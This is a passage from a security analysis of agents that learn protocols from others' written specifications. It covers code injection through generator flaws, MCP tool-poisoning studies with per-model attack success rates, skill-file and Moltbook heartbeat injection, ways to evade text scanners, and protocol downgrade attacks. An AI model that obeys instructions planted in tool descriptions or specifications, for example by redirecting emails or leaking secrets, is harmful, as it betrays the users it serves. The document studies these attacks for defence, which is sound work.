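The second experiment is closer to what agents would do on an open network. For each of the four protocols, the models wrote their own specifications, either from scratch or by extending a basic version. They produced 720 documents. The model that wrote a document compiled it twice and a different Claude model compiled it once, which made 2,160 attempts. Emilov then compared the resulting programs with each other, since these protocols had no reference program:

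| Protocol | Same model, functional | Same model, stored data | Different models, functional | Different models, stored data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Echo | 96% | 57% | 84% | 41% |
| Content | 86% | 82% | 76% | 74% |
| Payment | 92% | 49% | 92% | 49% |
| File transfer | 79% | 61% | 24% | 18% |

The requirement to pass the tests matters more. Between 84 and 89 per cent of attempts passed, depending on the model and temperature. The rest failed because the code or the tests in the document were wrong. An agent whose code failed would return to plain messages, so two agents are less likely to end up with compatible routines than the agreement rates suggest.

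The rate of 24 per cent for file transfer means about three in four pairs from different models behaved differently. Emilov attributes this to the protocol's complexity. But the fixed payment protocol has as many messages and test vectors as the fixed file-transfer protocol, and using different models did not reduce agreement on payment. Something other than size must be involved, perhaps the number of decisions a program must make when reassembling a file, but Emilov's results don't identify the cause.

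Even with the same model, 8 per cent of payment pairs and 21 per cent of file-transfer pairs disagreed, so Emilov's claim that a "single-model community is safe" is too optimistic. A group of friends could agree to use one model, but an agent that meets strangers can't choose which model they run.

Agreement also doesn't guarantee that either program is right. Two programs from the same model could share a misreading and still get a perfect score. The reference program would have revealed this for the fixed specifications, but programs written from the new ones could only be compared with each other.

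The experiment suggests a precaution. A receiver could have two different models compile the same document and compare how the resulting programs behave, including on messages that the author's examples don't cover. If the programs behave differently, the document may be ambiguous, and the receiver can ask the author to clarify it. SAGE similarly asks a person to rewrite a sentence that has several meanings. This precaution would roughly double the work of writing a routine, and it would miss any mistake that both models make.

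Three features of the study probably made agreement easier. All the models came from Anthropic, so they may interpret vague text in similar ways. Another Claude model helped design the document format and write the experiment's code, which may have made the format suit Claude particularly well. And while Agora's documents can be much looser, DelftClaw's contain tables that fix how agents encode each field, so two programs rarely had to guess the layout of a message.

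Emilov also wrote the four fixed specifications, the reference programs and the test scenarios. An author tends to test for the misunderstandings he has thought of, and he has usually already edited the specification to prevent them.

### An experiment with strangers

Emilov proposes using test vectors from an independent person, adding models from other companies and testing larger groups of agents. An experiment that settled the question for agents on an open network would need a hostile author as well. It could work like this:

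1. *Independent authors.* People with no connection to the system write specifications for ordinary tasks in their own style. A separate group writes the reference programs and the tests, and keeps both hidden from the models.

2. *Several vendors.* Models from at least four companies compile every document several times, with no information beyond the text. The results include attempts that fail.

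3. *Every combination.* Each program exchanges messages with all the others. The researchers also use software to search for messages that two programs handle differently, as Fakhoury and colleagues did with Z3 for message formats. They count misread messages separately from cases in which two programs read a message alike but act on it differently.

4. *Hostile authors.* In an isolated test network, some authors try to write documents that pass all their own tests but lead two agents to act differently. The agents don't know which documents these are.

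The honest documents would show whether a written specification can replace shared code between well-meaning strangers. To be confident that fewer than 1 per cent of pairs disagree, the researchers would need about 300 independent pairs with no disagreement. They would need this result for each type of protocol, because Emilov's average across the four types would have hidden the problem with file transfer.

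For the hostile documents, an average would be misleading even within one type of protocol. Most exchanges may never involve an ambiguity that an honest author introduced by accident, but a hostile author chooses where to put an ambiguity and needs only one that works. The researchers should therefore report the worst document each author could produce in a fixed amount of time, and how often the receiving agents noticed a problem before exchanging any real messages.

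## Can a receiver recognise a hostile specification?

An ambiguous specification causes trouble once agents start to exchange messages, but a hostile one can do harm sooner, while the receiver is still turning it into a routine. Text from the document can end up as commands in the generated code, or the model can follow an instruction the sender put in the document. Programmers faced the first problem long before agents existed, because they often use ordinary software to generate code from another company's description of its service.

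### Descriptions that became code

Many companies describe their web services in OpenAPI, a standard format for listing a service's addresses, inputs and outputs. A developer can give the description to a code generator, which copies values from it into a template for a client program. The generator must first escape each value, marking any special characters so that the programming language treats them as text. Otherwise, part of a value can end up outside its quotation marks and run as code.

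Swagger Codegen, a widely used code generator, didn't escape some of the values it took from API descriptions. According to Rapid7's *R7-2016-06* (2016), a hostile description could therefore add commands to the generated code in at least four programming languages. Rapid7 recommended encoding each value to suit the place where it appears in the code, and offered the developers a fix.

The developers accepted the fix but thought the danger was tiny, replying that it would be "an extremely strange workflow" to run a generated server unchanged, with full privileges, without looking at the code (Swagger, 2016). Most of that workflow is now normal for agents that learn protocols. Nobody reads Bob's routine before it runs, although a careful owner would at least limit its privileges.

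A year later, attackers exploited a similar flaw in how Microsoft's .NET software read WSDL, an older format for describing web services. Palo Alto Networks explains that the WSDL parser turned the description into source code, which the computer then compiled and loaded. The victim only had to open a document, which fetched the description from the attackers' server. SecurityWeek's *NET Zero-Day Flaw Exploited to Deliver FinFisher Spyware* reports that the attackers used the flaw to send commercial spyware to Russian-speaking targets. Microsoft's *Office 365 Advanced Threat Protection defense for corporate networks* records that the company fixed the flaw in September 2017.

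### The same mistake in 2026

Code generators still have this problem. Four security notices about Orval, which generates web clients from OpenAPI descriptions, appeared in 18 days. OSV's *CVE-2026-22785* (2026), published on 12 January, describes a summary field that Orval copied into code without escaping it. On 21 January, OSV's *GHSA-h526-wf6g-67jv* (2026) reported a similar flaw in another part of the program. On 22 January, GCVE's *Orval Mock Generation Code Injection via const* (2026) reported one in the code that produces test data. On 30 January, GitLab's *CVE-2026-25141* (2026) reported that one of the repairs was incomplete.

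GitLab's *Advisories for Nuget/Microsoft.OpenApi.Kiota package* (2026) lists ten notices this year for Kiota, Microsoft's generator. In nine of them, the attack starts with a hostile API description. In five of these, the description could add code to the generated client. Two involve references to files outside the intended folder. In another, the description could make Kiota fetch web addresses or read local files while generating the client. In the last, Kiota showed developers an installation command from the description as if it were Kiota's own recommendation.

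Fixing a code generator doesn't fix the code it has already produced. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-41134* (2026) therefore advises users of the Kiota generator to install the new version and then regenerate their clients. An agent that discovers a fault in how it writes routines would likewise have to regenerate every routine it has saved.

protobuf.js reads schemas for Protocol Buffers, a compact message format that Google developed. It has more than 48 million downloads a week. In April, OSV's *GHSA-xq3m-2v4x-88gg* (2026) rated a flaw in it at 9.8 out of 10 for severity, because type names from a schema could reach generated code without enough checking. In June, Tokarev (2026), in *Proto6*, described six more. Five came from treating parts of a schema or message as harmless data, and the sixth was a missing limit on how deeply messages could be nested. The repairs check names before they enter the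 code, block dangerous property names and limit nesting.

Two more generators had similar flaws in July. GitLab's *CVE-2026-55415* (2026) covers one that writes Python, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54664* (2026) covers one that writes TypeScript. In both cases, the injected code runs as soon as another program imports the generated file. An agent that tests a routine before adopting it would therefore run the hostile code when it loads the routine for the first test, so the test needs the same confinement as the finished routine.

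Most of these flaws are harmless if the developer trusts whoever wrote the description, and the notices often recommend using only trusted descriptions. An agent meant to learn from strangers can't follow that advice. OSV recommends that developers who must accept untrusted schemas restrict them before loading them, and process them in isolation. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Morag of Cyera, the company behind the June research, as saying that the conditions for such attacks are "increasingly common" because AI and data systems now routinely exchange schemas.

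The repairs don't carry over directly to routines written by a language model. A conventional generator inserts outside text into the code at a fixed set of places, so its developers can find and protect each one, although Orval's needed several attempts. A model writes each routine afresh, so the places can differ each time. However, a model doesn't need to copy any prose into the code. The receiver could forbid comments and use an ordinary program to check that the only text taken from the document is short field names made of letters and digits.

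A receiver could also avoid generating code. Tokarev explains that protobuf.js generates code for speed, since it would otherwise have to consult the schema again for every message. The extra time wouldn't matter for a weather forecast, and CBCL is fast even without generated code.

### Poisoned tool descriptions

A specification can also harm the receiver through the model that reads it. Nobody seems to have measured this for protocol documents, but researchers have studied it in detail for MCP tool descriptions. The security company Invariant Labs named the attack "tool poisoning" in 2025. The attacker puts an instruction in a tool's description, which the agent reads while deciding which tools to use, so the attack can work even if the tool never runs.

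In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested 20 language model configurations against 1,348 attacks. They added a poisoned description to the genuine tools of 45 real MCP servers, gave the model an ordinary request, and recorded which tools it tried to call. An attack succeeded if the model tried to use one of the genuine tools to cause the intended harm.

On average, 36.5 per cent of attacks succeeded. The highest rate was 72.8 per cent, against OpenAI's o1-mini. The most effective attacks changed a detail of something the user had asked for, such as the recipient of an email, and succeeded 46.7 per cent of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in fewer than 3 per cent of cases. When attacks failed, it was usually because the model had ignored the instruction.

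Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Their clearest evidence is from Qwen3, which can run with or without a reasoning step. Reasoning raised the attacks' success rate by 22 to 35 percentage points in all four sizes of the model.

That pattern no longer holds for every developer. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, tested 18 models in July 2026 and let the tools run. Each agent had access to a genuine server, a hostile server and a folder containing a planted secret. A separate web server recorded any attempt to contact the attacker. The researchers combined the models with 45 attacks and 12 setups, namely 11 frameworks (software libraries for building agents) and a direct connection to the model. Attacks succeeded in 22.9 per cent of the valid runs, but the rate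 depended heavily on the model:

| Model | Successful attacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 of 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 of 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 of 527 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 of 534 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 of 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 of 530 | 14.5% |
| GLM-5 | 129 of 530 | 24.3% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 114 of 527 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 233 of 533 | 43.7% |
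| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 of 493 | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models did much better than its older ones, while Mistral's newer model did worse. Upgrading a receiver to a newer model therefore may not make it safer.

The attacks counted as successful varied in severity. The secret reached the attacker's web server in 255 runs, or 2.8 per cent of the valid ones. That figure understates the danger, because about half of the successful attacks used a tool on the hostile server that recorded the agent's call but was programmed not to forward anything. A real attacker would have received the data at that point.

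The low rates should also be read with some caution. DeepSeek-R1 had a rate of 70.9 per cent in MCPTox and only 3.6 per cent here, but the attacks and scoring were different, so the lower figure isn't evidence of improvement. Shaikh and Montaruli also didn't measure how often each model completed the same tasks without an attack. A model that is bad at using tools would look safe in this test because it would fail at the attacker's task too. Since all the attacks derive from published techniques, some models may have seen similar ones in training.

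The frameworks added almost no protection. Nine of the 12 setups had overall attack success rates between 23.4 and 26.1 per cent, and the researchers found no code in any framework that checks descriptions for hostile text. Pydantic AI had a lower rate, 16.6 per cent, only because it refuses to load two tools with the same name. AG2's rate was 4.6 per cent because it seldom completed the final call.

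Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all of them. The maintainers of MCP's software library replied that the agent's application should review tool calls. LangChain said its library is supposed to pass descriptions on unchanged. Microsoft pointed out that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes MCP servers as trusted. deepset, which makes Haystack, gave a similar answer but promised to explain the risk more clearly. Each position is defensible, but together they leave the receiver's owner to make a check that many owners probably assume somebody else has made.

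Better models also help more against some kinds of attack than others. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compares GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using tools that web pages offer to agents. Two attacks that exploited weaknesses in the protocol still worked 94 and 100 per cent of the time on the newer models. The five attacks that relied on the wording of a description had average success rates of 0 to 59 per cent on the newer models, and three of the five worked less often than on the older models.

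### Documents that agents are supposed to follow

A tool description only has to explain what a tool does, so an order to do something else is out of place. A protocol specification consists largely of instructions the receiver is supposed to follow. This makes it more like a skill file, a document that teaches an agent how to do a kind of task.

Models seem more vulnerable to attacks in skill files than in web pages. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports that models which resisted all 140 hand-written attacks in a web browser could still fail when the attack was in a skill file for a programming agent. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were among those that often carried out the harmful instruction. Good results with web pages are therefore weak evidence that an agent will resist attacks in documents it has been told to obey. The skill files were written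 for the experiment, so the result doesn't show how common hostile skills are.

The largest public example of agents learning from such a document is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Agents post in topic-based communities and vote on each other's posts. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reproduces the site's homepage, with claimed totals of more than 2.8 million agents and 12 million comments.

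*Form Without Function* (2026) describes how an OpenClaw agent joins Moltbook by installing a skill file from the Moltbook website. The file contains an instruction to add Moltbook to the agent's "heartbeat", a list of things it does regularly without being asked. Every 30 minutes, the agent downloads a second file from the site and follows its steps, such as reading the latest posts and perhaps writing a comment. This arrangement is looser than Agora's because the agent doesn't generate a parser or a routine, but as in Agora, the agent learns how to communicate from a text that someone else controls.

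Checking the skill file before installation would reveal little about what the agent will do next week, because Moltbook's operators, or anyone who broke into their website, could change the second file and reach every active agent within half an hour. The same channel can also improve behaviour. During the study, Moltbook added a file of rules limiting how often agents could post and what new members could do.

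*Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) examines how an agent that reads posts in the background can take strangers' claims into its memory while its owner isn't watching, along with votes and other signals that make those claims look credible. A hostile instruction can therefore reach the agent through a post, even if Moltbook's own files don't contain it.

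The agents do discuss these dangers. *What Software Engineering Looks Like to AI Agents?* (2026) found that security and trust was the largest theme in their technical posts, at 27.4 per cent. One agent advised others to check which files a skill touches, where it sends data, what permissions it needs, who wrote it and how often it changes. The advice is sensible, but the post is not evidence that its author or any other agent checks skills.

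### How much a passed check is worth

A check gives the receiver evidence only if hostile documents fail it more often than honest ones. One way to measure this is to divide the share of honest documents that pass by the share of hostile documents that pass. A ratio of 1 means that passing is no evidence of honesty, and a higher ratio means that passing is stronger evidence.

| Check | Honest documents that pass | Hostile documents that pass | Honest share divided by hostile share |
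|---|---|---|---|
| Hash supplied by the sender | All | All | 1 |
| Sender's own test vectors | 84–89% in Emilov's second experiment | Not measured, but probably similar | About 1 |
| Text scanner | 92.8% | 55.6% | 1.7 |

A hash supplied by the sender will match whether the document is hostile or honest. Recording the hash of a tool's description on first contact is little better, because a description that was hostile from the start will never trigger an alarm. With a saved hash of Moltbook's heartbeat file, an agent could at least have detected that its instructions had changed, though not whether the change was harmful.

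A routine can pass all the sender's test vectors while also doing something they don't cover. If Bob's routine returned the right forecast and also copied a customer record, a test that compared only the forecast would pass. The receiver can add its own tests and record every file and network address the routine tries to use, but hostile code might behave normally until a particular date or message.

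A signature is better evidence if the signer has a reputation to lose, so one from a national weather service counts for much more than one from a domain registered yesterday. But if someone breaks into even a reputable, honest author's system and changes the document before the author signs it, the signature will still be valid.

Shaikh and Montaruli's text scanner flags descriptions that contain typical instruction patterns, encoded text or more than 500 characters. It rejected 20 of the 45 attacks and flagged nine of 125 harmless descriptions from ten public servers. Six of those nine only recommended another tool on the same server, which is normal in documentation.

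If one document in 100 is hostile and the scanner performs as it did in this test, 0.6 per cent of the documents that pass will still be hostile, and about one in 17 of those it flags will be. In practice, the scanner would probably do worse, because an author who knew its rules could word the document to avoid them. It missed attacks in other languages and attacks phrased as company policy. Its limit of 500 characters would also flag nearly all protocol documents, because they are much longer than tool descriptions.

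### What reviewers catch

Unlike a scanner, a language model can judge meaning. In the July results, Claude Opus 4.8 resisted 98.5 per cent of attacks, but a reviewer must also report the attacks it resists. Opus explicitly refused, citing the poisoned description, in 223 of its 530 runs (42 per cent). In most of the others it simply didn't carry out the instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explicitly refused in 17 of the 453 runs in which the attack failed. Neither model had been asked to look for attacks, so a dedicated reviewer might detect many more.

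A model can also identify text as a prompt injection and still follow it, as Claude Sonnet 5 did in four of the ten attacks that succeeded against it. A receiver should therefore have an ordinary program block the document if the reviewer judges it hostile, rather than leave the decision to the model that is about to use it.

Research on reviewers mostly concerns an agent's actions. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, had a second model compare each proposed tool call with the user's request. The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Terra and fell for only one of 43 attacks without any defence, so the reviewer had little to improve. The reviewer stopped no additional attacks, and the share of harmless tasks that failed rose to 11.5 per cent. Shaw rightly considers the comparison too small to show that such reviewers are useless.

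Other detectors have better published figures, but these are easy to misread. Shaikh and Montaruli cite MindGuard, which inspects a model's internal attention patterns and has a precision of 94 to 99 per cent. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, so it doesn't measure how many attacks the detector missed. MindGuard also needs access to the model's internals, which companies that sell models over the internet don't usually provide.

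There seem to be no published figures on how often people recognise a hostile specification. The history of code generators gives some reason for doubt. In January, Orval's developers missed instances of the kind of flaw they were looking for, although finding a flaw in a program is different from finding a bad sentence in a document. People do have one advantage they once lacked, since attacks written in characters they can't see failed in all 209 of Shaikh and Montaruli's runs.

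Reviewers could also examine the routine instead of the specification. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) mentions TrustDesc, a system that writes a tool's description from its code so that the original author's wording never reaches the agent. Similarly, after generating a routine, a receiver could have a second model describe the code without seeing the specification, then compare that description with the job its owner wanted done. Any text copied into the code could still influence the second model, which is another reason to keep prose out of routines.

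### Rejecting what can't be checked

No program can determine in every case what another program will do, so no reviewer can be right about every possible routine. A receiver can still screen specifications by accepting only those it can verify as safe and rejecting the rest. Linux does this with eBPF programs, so it rejects some safe ones. Wrongly rejecting a safe specification is less of a problem for an agent than for most software, because the agent can usually still send a message in English or find another service.

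This reply works for code and formal grammars, where the receiver can define exactly what it will accept. It is much weaker for prose, where a harmful instruction may differ from a legitimate one only in its context. An instruction to copy records to an outside server, for instance, may be legitimate in a backup protocol but would be theft in a weather protocol. *Skill-Inject* (2026), a benchmark for skill files, includes 30 instructions that an agent should never follow and 41 whose acceptability depends on context.

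A strict receiver could remove the prose before its main model sees the document, and keep only the grammar, the tables of fields and the test vectors. It would then implement some protocols incorrectly. With DelftClaw's echo protocol, for example, it would lose the instruction to add an exclamation mark, so it would return the wrong text. An honest author could prevent this by including a test vector with the exclamation mark. For more complicated behaviour, such as handling a payment that arrives twice, a few examples might not be enough to replace the explanation.

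### A test for model review

To find out whether a reviewing model is good enough, researchers would need to test it on complete specifications, some honest and some hostile. The hostile set should include documents meant to corrupt the generated code as well as ones meant to instruct the model. The honest set should include documents that look suspicious but have a legitimate purpose, such as a backup protocol that sends records elsewhere. Otherwise, the model could get a perfect score by rejecting anything that mentions sensitive data.

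The hostile authors should know how the reviewer works and be able to revise their documents after each rejection. The test should run on an isolated network. Shaw cites research in which attackers who adapted to eight defences beat them more than half the time. A reviewer that catches a fixed list of published attacks might do no better against attackers who adapt.

The researchers would also have to check that the attacks took place. Shaw audited an earlier benchmark and found that 39 of its 43 attacks had never reached the agent. The benchmark also wrongly counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used a certain tool, even for the user's own task. This scoring gave a success rate of 21.7 per cent, while the true rate on the same recorded runs was 1.2 per cent. For specifications, the test should record that the reviewer received the whole document, and should count a miss only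 if the resulting routine or the agent caused the specific harm the author intended.

The miss rate a receiver can accept depends on how many attempts a hostile peer can make. If a reviewer misses 1 per cent of hostile documents and the attempts are independent, an attacker with 100 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through. To keep that chance below 5 per cent over 1,000 attempts, the reviewer could miss no more than about one document in 20,000. Showing this would take a test of roughly 60,000 hostile documents with no misses, and even that would not be enough if attackers learned from each rejection. A receiver that also confines its routines and denies tool access to the model that reads the specification could accept a much higher miss rate, because each miss would do less damage.

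## What happens when negotiation fails or is made to fail

An agent that rejects a specification can usually go back to natural language, so it can be strict about which specifications it accepts. Marro and colleagues treat this fallback as one of Agora's strengths, because a failed routine makes a conversation more expensive but doesn't end it. Emilov similarly writes that a DelftClaw protocol that won't compile "degrades to natural language rather than blocking the conversation".

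Security engineers have learned to distrust systems that switch to a weaker method whenever a better one fails, because anyone who can cause the failure can force the switch. Making two parties use a weaker protocol or version than the best one both support is called a downgrade attack. The best-documented cases involve TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic.

### How TLS agrees on its settings

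TLS has several versions and works with many cryptographic algorithms. A browser and a server start each connection with a handshake that settles which ones they will use. In TLS 1.2, a typical handshake has five steps:

1. *Offer.* The browser sends the highest version it supports, a random number and a list of cipher suites, which are named sets of algorithms.

2. *Choice.* The server picks a version and a cipher suite. It sends them with its own random number and its certificate.

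3. *Key exchange.* The server sends the values from which the two sides will calculate their keys. It signs these values and both random numbers, but not its choice of cipher suite.

4. *Keys.* The browser replies with its own values, and both sides calculate the session keys.

5. *Final check.* Each side uses the new keys to compute a code from the handshake messages it has seen. If somebody altered a message on the way, the codes don't match and the connection ends.

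The final check protects the offer and the choice with keys that depend on that same offer and choice. An attacker who changes the offer or the choice so that the two sides agree on weak enough keys can work out those keys, forge the check's codes and hide the change.

### POODLE, FREAK and Logjam

The POODLE attack (2014) exploited the way many web browsers responded to a failed handshake, which was to retry with an older protocol version whatever the cause of the failure. An attacker who blocked the first attempts could force the browser down to SSL 3.0, a predecessor of TLS with a flaw that exposed data such as login cookies. The handshake's final check did not detect the interference because it covered only the attempt that succeeded. Engineers responded by adding a signal that marks a retry, and browser makers disabled SSL 3.0.

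The FREAK attack (2015) exploited "export-grade" cipher suites, which date from when US rules limited the strength of exported encryption. Many servers still accepted these suites, whose key-exchange keys had at most 512 bits. Nothing authenticated the server's choice of suite until the final check, so an attacker could make the server choose an export-grade suite without the browser's knowledge. The browser should still have rejected the short key, but some browsers had a bug that made them accept it. Developers fixed the bug, and server operators disabled the old suites.

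Logjam (2015) was a similar attack on Diffie-Hellman, another method of key exchange, but it didn't depend on such a bug. The server's signature didn't cover its choice of suite, so a browser that supported only strong suites could receive weak key values without being able to tell that they belonged to an export-grade suite. Browser makers responded by rejecting short keys, and operators again disabled the old suites.

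Alashwali and Rasmussen (2018), in *What's in a Downgrade?*, compared fifteen published attacks by what changed, which kind of weakness allowed it, how the attacker did it, and how much damage resulted. Their categories separate the three cases above and two others:

| Case | What changed | Weakness | Method | Security afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POODLE | Version | Implementation: browsers retried with older versions | Blocking messages | Broken |
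| FREAK | Algorithm | Implementation: a browser bug | Altering messages | Broken |
| Logjam | Algorithm | Design: the server didn't sign its choice | Altering messages | Broken |
| Encrypted email | The whole TLS layer | Design: encryption was optional | Altering messages | Broken |
| A draft of TLS 1.3 | Algorithm | Design: the record restarted after a retry request | Adding a message | Weakened |

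"Weakened" means that the two sides ended up with a less preferred option that nobody had yet broken. Only two of the fifteen attacks were this mild, partly because Alashwali and Rasmussen assumed the worst case for attacks that nobody had carried out.

Email is the closest precedent for agents that fall back to natural language. Many mail servers encrypt a connection if the other side offers to, and otherwise send the message as plain text. A survey that Alashwali and Rasmussen cite found evidence of corrupted encryption requests affecting more than 41,000 mail servers. The mail still arrived, but with no encryption at all rather than an older version of it.

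### How engineers repaired TLS

SSL 2.0 lacked the final check, so an attacker could edit the list of cipher suites. SSL 3.0 added the check, but an attacker could avoid it by making both sides use SSL 2.0. A safeguard found only in the new version gives little protection while both sides still accept the old one.

RFC 7507, an internet standard from 2015, addressed the browsers' retries without cutting off old servers:

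1. The browser offers its highest version, and the attempt fails.

2. The browser tries again with a lower version and adds a special value to its list of cipher suites. The value isn't a real cipher suite. It means "this is a retry".

3. If the server supports a higher version than the browser is now offering, the first failure was suspicious, so the server refuses the connection.

4. If the server really is old, it ignores the unknown value and the connection goes ahead.

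An attacker who removes the signal changes the offer, and the final check should reveal that change. But the signal helps only if both sides have installed it and the attacker can't break the keys during the handshake.

TLS 1.3, which the IETF published in 2018, removed the circular weakness. The server now signs a record of the handshake so far, including the browser's offer and the server's choice, with the long-term key tied to its certificate. Weak session keys therefore no longer help an attacker forge the evidence.

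An attacker could try to push both sides back to TLS 1.2, where the server doesn't sign that record. To guard against this, a TLS 1.3 server that ends up using an older version puts a fixed marker in the last eight bytes of its random number. A TLS 1.3 browser that finds the marker ends the connection, because the marker shows that both sides support a newer version. This protection works when the older version uses Diffie-Hellman, because the server then signs the random number, but not when it uses the older RSA key exchange, which has no signature at that point.

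The designers also removed export-grade suites, RSA key exchange and custom Diffie-Hellman values from TLS 1.3. This is the simplest repair, since nobody can negotiate an option the protocol no longer offers. Even so, Alashwali and Rasmussen list three downgrade attacks on the tenth draft of TLS 1.3. One worked because the record of the handshake restarted when the server asked for a retry. Later drafts continued the record across retries.

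The problem came back in SSH, one of the internet's most closely studied protocols, which administrators use to log in to remote computers. In December 2023, five years after TLS 1.3 appeared, Bäumer, Brinkmann and Schwenk of Ruhr University Bochum published an attack called Terrapin. SSH authenticated only parts of its handshake and did not reset its message counters when encryption started. With some common encryption modes, an attacker could therefore delete the first encrypted messages without either side noticing. One of these could be a list of optional features, and without it the two sides might use weaker signature algorithms for logins or lose a defence against keystroke timing analysis. The fix resets the counters when encryption starts and rejects unexpected messages during the handshake, but both sides must support it.

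### An older version of a payment protocol

The same pattern has already appeared in agent protocols. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025, lets a shopping agent pay on its user's behalf. The user approves purchases through a mandate, a signed record of what the agent may buy and how much it may pay. Researchers found ways to reuse mandates in version 0.1 or attach them to a different purchase. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added defences against these attacks.

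*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh et al., 2026) shows how an agent could lose those defences before it signs anything. The shopping agent finds a merchant by downloading an A2A agent card, which also identifies the merchant's AP2 version. If the agent doesn't verify the card and accepts an identifier that only resembles the right one, an attacker on the network can direct it to a service that supports only version 0.1. The user might then approve one payment of €20 and have no protection against that approval being used again. All the later signatures are valid, so neither the user nor the merchant sees a problem.

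To fix this, the agent should check that the identifier exactly matches a value stored in advance or one from a signed card. If it doesn't, the agent must abandon the purchase rather than try the older version. This combines two lessons from TLS by authenticating the choice and removing the old option.

Aviv and colleagues rated this flaw as one of eight high-risk threats among the 48 they identified. It doesn't depend on shared tools or a complicated marketplace, so even a simple pair of agents could have it. They demonstrated it only on their own test system because no complete public deployment of AP2 existed, so its prevalence is unknown. The flaw should be easy to find, since a plain check of source code and configuration detected it in all five runs when they tested their scanner. A language model that probed a test copy of the agent detected it in two.

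Merchants may not like the repair. *SoK* (Hofmeier, Basin and colleagues, 2025) reviews attacks on contactless bank cards and lists backward compatibility and the wish to accept as many payments as possible among the underlying causes. A wrongly refused payment can drive a customer away, and a shop that uses AP2 will have the same reason to accept an old version.

### Version negotiation in MCP and A2A

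The Model Context Protocol (MCP) dropped its opening handshake in July 2026. Under the current rules in its *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026), each request names the version it uses. A server that doesn't support that version must return an error listing the versions it supports, and the client should choose one of them or tell its user that none is compatible.

Many servers still use the older handshake, so a client that supports both versions has to find out which one the server uses. If the server runs as a program on the same computer, the client sends a test request and falls back to the older handshake if it gets no answer or an error it doesn't recognise as modern. Over the web, the client also falls back if the server rejects its request without a recognisable modern error. This closely resembles the browser behaviour behind POODLE, where browsers also treated an unexplained failure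 as evidence that the server was old.

The versioning rules don't require the list of versions or the error to be signed. Over the web, HTTPS normally protects both, so an outsider can't forge the reply. But HTTPS protects the connection only as far as the next machine, which may be a company's gateway rather than the server. Such intermediaries have a poor security record. Alashwali and Rasmussen cite measurements in which 10 to 40 per cent of TLS connections through proxies offered cryptographic options already known to be broken.

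The consequences depend on how old a protocol version the client will accept. Model Context Protocol's *Protocol Versions*, a list of the versions its Ruby library supports, shows that the first version, from November 2024, came before the protocol's standard method of authorisation, which was added in March 2025. A client can also record that a server uses an old version, so one false result may persist after the fault that caused it has ended.

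Developers can prevent this. In the TypeScript library, according to Model Context Protocol's *Protocol versions*, they can pin the July 2026 version so the client never falls back, or choose an automatic mode that tries that version first and falls back if necessary. By default, the client uses the 2025 handshake without checking for anything newer, so a developer who changes nothing doesn't get the July 2026 version even from a server that supports it. Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28* adds that the automatic mode can't fall back if the developer has removed all the older versions from the client's list.

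Maloyan and Namiot propose an extension to MCP in which the client warns the user if a server that previously provided valid security credentials stops providing them. This can't help on first contact, which is the usual situation with an unknown peer. During migration, the default setting would also accept servers without credentials after a warning.

An A2A agent publishes a card that lists the protocol version for each of its addresses, and the client states its own version in a header on each request. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the agent treats a request without this header as version 0.3, not the latest version. An agent that supports only version 1.0 returns an error to an older client, so the operator decides whether the old version remains available.

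A client that verifies the card's signature also authenticates the list of versions, because the list is part of the card. The signature doesn't cover the header, which depends on HTTPS for protection. An agent can also mark an extension such as AP2 as required, and Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* explains that clients must then comply with it. That protects the agent from clients that would ignore the extension. But a false card can omit the requirement, so a client needs its own rule about what to insist on.

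### When agents return to natural language

Agora and DelftClaw go further than an older version. When they fall back, the protocol disappears:

| Protocol | What happens after a failure | What protects the choice |
|---|---|---|
| TLS 1.3 | The connection ends | The server's signature on the handshake |
| MCP | A retry, or the older handshake if the client allows it | HTTPS, for servers on the web |
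| A2A | An error, or version 0.3 if the agent supports it | HTTPS, and an optional signature on the list of versions |
| Agora | Natural language | HTTPS |
| DelftClaw | Plain messages | No separate protection for the decision to fall back |

In Agora, the sender chooses the protocol, and a message does not show whether the two agents previously had a working routine or why they stopped using it. CBCL addresses one small part of this problem by rejecting a dialect that has a familiar name but a different hash.

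The TLS repairs are designed for an honest browser and server with an attacker between them. A signed handshake proves to each side what the other offered. But when an agent meets an unknown peer, the peer itself may be hostile, and it can sign a list that contains only weak options. It doesn't have to make a routine fail either, because Agora lets it write in natural language from the start. A signature can't prevent this, so the receiver has to decide for itself what it will accept from an unknown peer.

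Negotiation can also fail without an attack, which makes the decision harder. In Emilov's second experiment, 11 to 16 per cent of attempts to compile a model-written specification failed. If failures were independent, at least one agent would have to fall back in 21 to 29 per cent of pairs, even with no attacker. The true figure is probably lower, because a faulty document tends to fail for both agents. An agent that treated each failure as an attack would raise many false alarms. A failure would be much stronger evidence of an attack with Emilov's own specifications, which compiled every time.

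Nobody appears to have tested either system's fallback against a hostile peer. Neither Marro's team nor Emilov deliberately made an agent fall back, although the survey *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) lists protocol downgrades among the threats to agents like the ones DelftClaw is meant for.

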